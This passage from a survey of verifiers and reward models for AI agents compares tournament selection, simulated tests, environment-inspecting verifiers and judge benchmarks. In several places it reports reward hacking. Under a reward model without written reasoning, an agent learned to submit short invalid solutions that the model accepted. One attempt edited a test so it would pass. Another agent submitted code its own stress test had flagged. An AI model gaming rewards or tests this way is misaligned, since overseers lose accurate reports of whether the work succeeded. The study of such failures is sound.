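This takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 trajectories and 3 pivots, that is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74, while comparing every pair takes 190. The actual number is slightly lower because the later rounds skip pairs already compared in the ring.

The tournament rescales the trajectories' scores to between 0 and 1, then uses the Bradley–Terry probability σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) as the result of each comparison, so even the largest possible gap counts as only 0.73 of a win. The logistic function is almost a straight line over this range, so the tournament in effect ranks trajectories by their average lead in score over their opponents.

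On Terminal-Bench, with 20 trajectories per task, the designs differed less than their costs.

| Selection method | Total comparisons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | – | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, best result | 7,000 | 65.9% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

The tournament that used the fewest comparisons, about a tenth of the full number, achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. An engineer with a fixed budget might do better to use the rest for more informative judgements than for additional ones of the same kind.

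Selection has less room to improve stronger agents. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks in a single attempt, and choosing from five attempts raised this to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among three attempts, each by a different model. The chosen attempts solved 78.2% of problems, only 1.4 points more than the best of the three models alone. Kwok and colleagues also repeated the comparison of pairwise and pointwise selection on SWE-bench Lite and found that V1 led by 1.3 points, compared with the 5 points that Singh and colleagues found.

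### Choosing at every step

Beam search over an agent's steps would keep several unfinished trajectories, extend each one and retain those with the highest scores. Each trajectory needs its own copy of the environment, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A simpler version, used by Zou and colleagues, keeps one trajectory, samples several next actions and executes only the best.

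Kwok and colleagues tried this with their verifier. Increasing the number of candidate actions per step from one to nine raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. For a 50-step task, nine candidates per step means 450 proposed actions, as many as in nine complete attempts. They don't directly compare choosing among actions at each step with choosing among complete attempts for the same number of proposed actions. Choosing among complete attempts raised success more in their other Terminal-Bench experiment, but that experiment used 20 attempts and a different set-up.

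An unfinished trajectory is also harder to judge. The verifier's scores tended to rise over the course of both successful and failed attempts, with an average rank correlation between score and step number of 0.85 for successes and 0.77 for failures, so a rising score is weak evidence that an attempt will succeed.

### Simulating the tests

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict the result of running the tests, whereas the selectors described so far judge whether a repair looks right. The model writes out its reasoning and a simulated test report, then gives a reward of 1 if it predicts that every required test would pass and 0 otherwise. The aim is to avoid building a separate software environment for each of thousands of projects. A second model simulates the output of commands while the agent works, and an ordinary file system handles reading and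 editing.

They used the simulated tests to choose among attempts on SWE-bench Verified by their 32-billion-parameter agent.

| Selector | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands verifier | 55.0% | 59.6% |
| R2E-Gym verifier | 55.0% | 59.4% |
| SWE-World's simulated tests | 55.0% | 68.2% |

SWE-World's performance rose with every added candidate. The R2E-Gym verifier stopped improving at about five candidates, and the OpenHands verifier's performance fluctuated after three. Like SWE-RM, both verifiers predict YES or NO directly from the trajectory.

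Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning about how the code would run. But their model's prompt also contains the reference repair and the hidden tests, which the agent isn't given. The model can compare each attempt with a known answer, so the curves don't isolate the value of that reasoning. They also don't show how the model would perform on a new bug, which has no reference repair. Using this extra information is legitimate when training an agent on problems that already have answers. Even with it, the 32-billion-parameter model's reward matched the real tests on only 75% of trajectories.

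The reward model's written reasoning matters most when its score is used to train the policy. In an experiment with 4,000 training examples, written reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 58% to 71%. During reinforcement learning with the reasoning reward model, the agent improved steadily, and its success rate rose from 52.0% to 55.0%. When the reward model gave no reasoning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model accepted, and its trajectories became drastically shorter after about 20 training steps.

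### Verifiers that inspect the environment

A selector can also test the result of the agent's work, without needing a reference repair. For the date program, it could run each repaired version to compute the day after 28 February 2028. The version from the attempt that edited the test would still return 1 March instead of 29 February, regardless of what the agent wrote in its transcript.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, split this work among six language-model roles, coordinated by an ordinary program.

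1. One role turns the agent's record into a list of claims.
2. A second works out the checks each claim needs. For the final result, it sees the task and information about the starting environment, but not the agent's account, so the agent can't lower the standard.
3. A third looks for gaps in these checks and for demands that the task doesn't make.
4. Three more roles propose a procedure for each check, run it and review the evidence.
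5. The program combines the results into a verdict: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted.

A pass requires more than a language model's judgment, and a check that crashes never counts as a success. The result is evidence that someone else can reproduce by rerunning the checks, which a score of 0.52 doesn't provide.

The researchers tested this on 445 recorded Terminal-Bench attempts, five for each of 89 tasks. They replayed each attempt's commands to reconstruct its final environment. Selection could change the result only on the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed.

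| Selector | Tasks credited, of 36 |
|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, same language model, printed scores | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, strongest published version | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 30 |

The six-task lead is over a version of LLM-as-a-Verifier that couldn't use token probabilities, the method's main feature, and it shrinks to about two tasks against the version that could. The scoring rule may account for some of that remaining lead, because it credits a task whenever a passing attempt is among those tied for first. If one passing and one failing attempt are both "verified", the task counts as a full success, although a user who picked one at random would be right only half the time. Ties are much more likely with five verdicts than with continuous scores. The paper describes two different tie-breakers, based on violations of optional requirements and on the fraction of checks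 passed, but doesn't report how many ties remained.

Sun and colleagues also criticise LLM-as-a-Verifier because 77% of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Much of this clustering comes from the formula, which keeps every score between 0.27 and 0.73. Scores this close together can still rank attempts correctly, but they give an engineer little idea of how much to trust the choice.

The six failures had three causes. In two, the checks relied on files the agent had produced, so they confirmed its mistakes. In two more, the checks applied the task description too literally. For example, the verifier rejected a correct video-processing program for importing a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed. In the last two, the verifier couldn't run the decisive check, for example because the check needed an image model that was unavailable. Using a stronger language model fixed some errors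 in a few re-examined tasks, but not those from the first two causes.

Running checks can also reveal faults that the benchmark's tests miss. One task was to write a fast routine that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a 2 × 2 matrix for which an accepted solution returned a wrong eigenvector. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like a rounding bug, since the matrix contains entries around 10²³. However, the agent's own stress test had reported a similar failure, and the agent submitted the code anyway.

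Checking an attempt took tens of minutes, while making it took about three. LLM-as-a-Verifier takes only seconds per comparison. The long checks may be easier to justify while the agent is still working, because it can then correct its mistakes. With these checks, the same agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 tasks on finding software vulnerabilities instead of 37. But each task ran only once in each condition, and the checks made runs about ten times as long. On Terminal-Bench, the plain agent had no comparable extra computation, so some of that gain might have come from letting the agent try again.

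## Tests of how well reward models rank agent trajectories, 2025–2026

A best-of-N experiment tests the agent and the judge together. To test the judge alone, researchers label finished trajectories and count how often the judge agrees with the labels. The result depends heavily on the labels, and even careful people sometimes disagree about whether an agent succeeded.

### Web tasks with expert labels

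*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from four language-model agents on web tasks such as shopping, posting in forums and updating schedules in office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself without making progress.

Lù and colleagues then compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with those of the experts. They mainly measured precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, because engineers often train agents on the attempts a judge accepts. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall, the share of successful attempts it accepted, of 83.1%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%. One of these checks required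 the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence.

Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
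| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL. Lù and colleagues criticise the rules for reversing this order, but their judge also reversed it.

Many of the judge's mistakes came from relying on the agent's own account. In one task, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the judge described a completed purchase although the agent had only added the cereal to the cart. Judges were much worse at spotting side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

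*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that a judge based on o4-mini exceeded the earlier 70% ceiling on precision, reaching 81.2% on the WebArena tasks, slightly higher than the rule-based checks. But it missed 42% of the successful trajectories, nearly as many as the checks did.

### How far people agree

When a second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena attempts, the two agreed on 89.3% of them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar figure, 88.4%, for graduate students who labelled 931 trajectories of phone agents. Some of this agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

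κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

About half of the phone attempts succeeded, so two people guessing would agree about 50% of the time. Agreement of 88.4% therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77.

Other studies found much less agreement. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had at least two contractors label each of 106 web trajectories. Agreement between labelers (kappa) was 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the user got what they wanted, and 0.36 to 0.45 on how well the agent had worked. (An agent can work well and still fail, for example if the product is out of stock.) Rosset, Sharma and colleagues also re-examined 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had called successful, and judged 8 of them failures. Some of these disagreements may come from different standards,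 since the 2026 paper's guidelines count unrequested side effects as failures.

Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes criteria for the task before seeing the attempt, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It agreed with people's outcome labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa 0.58). When the contractors read its reasons, they changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, almost always from success to failure. People probably miss failures in long records, though some contractors may have deferred to the verifier.

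A newer or larger language model doesn't always make a better judge. When Rosset and colleagues put GPT-5.2 into two older judges, kappa on their in-house data rose from 0.31 to 0.43 for one and fell from 0.44 to 0.33 for the other. With GPT-5.2, both judges accepted fewer failed trajectories but rejected many more successful ones. In *iOSWorld* (2026), larger judges agreed with people no better than smaller ones on 128 phone trajectories, and GPT-5.4 rejected too many of them.

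Agreement can be far higher when a task comes with precise criteria, because the judge has less to decide. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge that checked a written list of requirements agreed with people on 97% of 100 phone trajectories. The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), which compares the actions that changed the environment with a reference solution, agreed with the labels on 98% of 450 trajectories.

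### Plan-RewardBench: pairs that are hard to tell apart

AgentRewardBench tests verdicts on single trajectories. Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench, released in April 2026, to test comparisons between two trajectories. It contains 1,171 pairs from tool-using agents, and both trajectories in a pair have the same task and tools.

| Task family | Pairs | What the judge has to notice | Kappa between two people |
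|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | Whether the agent refuses a harmful request in time | 0.86 |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | Whether it is honest about what its tools can do | 0.81 |
| Error recovery | 361 | Whether it changes something after a failure | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 484 | Whether it meets every requirement without inventing results | 0.71 |

The worse trajectory is a hard negative, meant to look almost as good as the better one. Most of the trajectories (70%) are ordinary attempts by several models, including their natural mistakes. In another 8%, fixed rules introduced faults such as a wrong budget or a repeated failed call. For the remaining 22%, a language model made small changes to the agent's text in a high-scoring attempt but left the tool calls and their results unchanged.

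Language models also supplied the labels, in four steps.

1. Three judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5, using criteria for its task family, and the median becomes its score.
2. If the scores differ by two points or more, or the judges disagree about a critical fault, another review follows. Wang and colleagues discard cases that remain unclear.
3. They pair a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one, including many pairs only one point apart.
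4. A model compares the two directly, and the pair stays in the benchmark only if this comparison confirms the label.

Two people then independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs, which gave the kappas in the table.

Language models that compare two trajectories are tested on each pair in both orders and the results are averaged, so a judge that always picks the first trajectory gets 50%. Scalar reward models score each trajectory separately, so they don't need to be tested in both orders.

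### No judge does well at everything

The table shows six of the 21 judges. A coin would score 50% in every column.

| Judge | Average | Refusal | Tools | Recovery | Hard multi-turn planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 69.96% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 68.8% |
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 69.21% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.07% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.3% | 47.5% |
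| GPT-5 | 68.54% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 66.46% | 56.9% | 65.5% | 75.4% | 61.4% |
| QRM-Gemma 27B (scalar) | 52.78% | 54.9% | 56.9% | 49.3% | 49.1% |

The average gives equal weight to seven groups of pairs, four of them from planning, so the 73 hard multi-turn pairs count as much as the 361 recovery pairs. Its sampling error is about plus or minus three points, so Qwen-Plus's lead over the 70-billion-parameter scalar model could easily be due to chance. The 27-billion-parameter scalar model did far worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

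All six scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on refusals. With only 51 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere from 36% to 64%, so none of them is clearly better than chance, while GPT-5 clearly is. Length may also affect these scores. The rejected refusal trajectories averaged 2,233 tokens and the preferred ones 1,219, whereas the two averages were nearly equal in the other families. A reward model that gives higher scores to longer trajectories would therefore do worse on refusals, even if safety had no effect on its scores.

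### Four ways to prefer the worse trajectory

Wang and colleagues describe four recurring errors.

**Misplaced safety priorities.** Judges often let an agent's earlier helpfulness outweigh a safety violation at the end of a trajectory. In one pair of trajectories, a user gets a long run of legitimate help with a hospital's computer system, then asks for a script to switch off a badge check on its tablets for 30 minutes. One agent refuses and suggests asking for an emergency exception, while the other writes the script. Judges also tend to prefer an agent that says it lacks the tools for a harmful request over one that refuses because the request is harmful, although the first agent might comply if it had the tools.

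A weak judge may favour an agent that ignores a change to the user's request. For example, if a user asks for a hotel under $300, then lowers the limit to $200 during the search, the judge may favour an agent that books a $280 room because the agent carried out the original plan without errors.

**Reward for needless tool use.** Judges often mark down a correct direct answer and favour an agent that called a tool for no reason, which Wang and colleagues call the effort bias. In one example of a needless call from the planning pairs, an agent adds 5, 10 and 15, gets 30, and later sends the same numbers to the calculator again. If a judge with this bias supplies the training reward, the agent can raise its score by making pointless calls.

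Judges often reward an agent simply for retrying, even when it retries without changing anything. In one example, two agents have to draw a rectangle and return the image. After an error message, the preferred agent adds a missing colour value and draws the rectangle. The other agent also draws the rectangle, but then receives an image reply with no data and repeats the same request twice. However, the preferred agent had received the same empty reply and never mentioned it, so a person could reasonably prefer the agent that noticed.

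### How far to trust the labels

That pair shows why the source of the labels matters. The kappas measure agreement between two people, so they can be high even when both people disagree with the labels the language models gave.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced the labels. The related models Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 took the first two places on irrelevant tools, and GPT-5 came first on refusals. They may have ranked highly because their judgments, including mistaken ones, are similar to those of the labelling models, or because they are good at those tasks. Both did poorly on hard multi-turn planning, so similar judgments can't explain all their results.

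Wang and colleagues used separate models to produce and label the trajectories, but the models that produced them overlapped with the judges under test. Versions of Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the trajectories, and GPT-5 made some of the small edits. A judge that favours its own writing would score higher when its attempt is the better one and lower when it is the worse one, so it is unclear whether this bias would raise or lower the judges' scores overall.

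### What happens as records get longer

Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench is fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several judges do worse than chance. It drops most sharply for the language models that compare two trajectories. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because these models have to read both trajectories at once.

The collapse above 32,000 tokens was probably measured on very few pairs. The longest trajectory in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens and the longest preferred one has 17,847, so only the combined length of a pair can exceed 32,000. The average trajectory is below 7,000 tokens in every group. The results differ when length is counted in turns. On trajectories with more than 30 turns, language-model judges scored 65.8% and scalar models 52.0%, the widest gap at any length. The judges did worse on trajectories of one to five turns,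 at 60.2%, probably because many of those come from the family with irrelevant or missing tools.

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested much longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens, but their pairs were answers to questions about long documents, not agent trajectories. In a first experiment, some of the four language-model judges were almost perfect below 1,000 tokens, but all four fell below 50% at 4,000. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0% on one task.

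On long inputs, the judges often failed to answer in the required format, which counts as wrong, so a score of 0% doesn't mean that a model ranked every pair backwards. Some models did better as inputs grew, so length alone can't fully explain the low scores. In the main results, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.4% at 4,000 tokens and 80.8% at 128,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 57.9% to 80.9%.

Tang and colleagues train judges using reliable labels for inputs that even strong models judge badly. To get each label, they show a strong model only the passages that matter and record its verdict, then put the other passages back to make a long training example. A second stage rewards the judge for verdicts that match its explanations. One small judge's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 73.9% at 128,000 tokens. It could have gained the first 49 points just by giving valid answers, since guessing would score 50%.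 The same data improved two scalar models, which can't get the format wrong, by only about two points. An agent's trajectory may also be harder to shorten in this way than a document, because an early step that looks harmless can turn out to matter much later.

### Newer judges and plausible failures

The judges tested on Plan-RewardBench are older than the best models of late 2026, so more recent evidence comes from other benchmarks. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of 203 attempts at tasks from fields such as finance, robotics and software. Both the agents and the judges could read instructions for each kind of task. The judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on successful attempts and on failed ones, was only 48% to 59%.

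The most common mistake was accepting a failure that looked plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 43 of the 47 successes, but also 124 of the 156 failures. Running it as an agent that could open the files hardly helped, with a balanced accuracy of 57%. This rose to 63% when Han and colleagues also gave it a guide on what to inspect, which they had revised using its mistakes on other tasks. Access to the evidence seems to be of limited use without guidance on what to inspect.

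Other benchmarks focus on faults that a simple check would miss. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) includes desktop tasks that look finished on screen although the saved files or settings are wrong. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) takes search-agent attempts that passed every outcome check and tests how well the sources support their answers.

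### What pairwise accuracy predicts

Two judges with the same pairwise accuracy can differ greatly in how often they select a successful attempt. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of nine tasks, and exactly one attempt at each task succeeds. Judge A always ranks the success second, so it ranks the success above eight of the nine failures, a pairwise accuracy of 89%, but never selects it. Judge B ranks the success first in eight tasks and last in the ninth, so its pairwise accuracy is also 89%, but it selects the success in 89% of tasks.

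Real judges seem less extreme. Wang and colleagues had five of their judges choose among four attempts by a Qwen3-32B agent on a test of tool use. Choosing at random scored 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5.

| Judge | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 55.1 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 54.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.5% | 52.1 |
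| RRM-32B | 66.5% | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7% | 49.4 |

The ranking of the judges stayed almost the same, and two judges whose accuracy differed by 3.5 points captured a quarter and nearly half of the possible gain. But the test covered only five judges, and the two best come from the same model family as the agent.

The size of a judge's mistakes matters as well. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a test on robot trajectories, GPT-5.1 ranked 71.6% of pairs correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked 71.3%. But Claude's choices lost slightly less progress on the task, so its errors must have fallen on pairs that were closer in progress.

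Accuracy on single attempts may be a weaker guide to how well a model picks a success from several attempts. In Han and colleagues' selection test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 59%, and a version of Claude with written criteria had 53%. Yet when they chose from ten attempts, Gemini picked a success 28.6% of the time and Claude 38.4%. Balanced accuracy, like the AUC, pools all the tasks, while selection compares attempts at the same task. The test covered only 14 tasks, so chance may also have contributed to the difference. GPT-5.2 did no better with ten attempts than with one, because it accepted about as many of the successes (47%) as of the failures (51%).

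Pairwise accuracy is an even weaker guide to how well a reward model will work in training. It ignores the sizes of the score gaps, which affect how strongly each attempt changes the policy. *SWE-RM* reports that training collapsed with one reward model that was almost as good at selection as another that kept training stable. The test pairs are also fixed, while a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of trajectory. A more direct test is to train agents with each judge and measure their success independently, as *SeekJudge* (2026) does with rule-based checks for agents that operate a computer.
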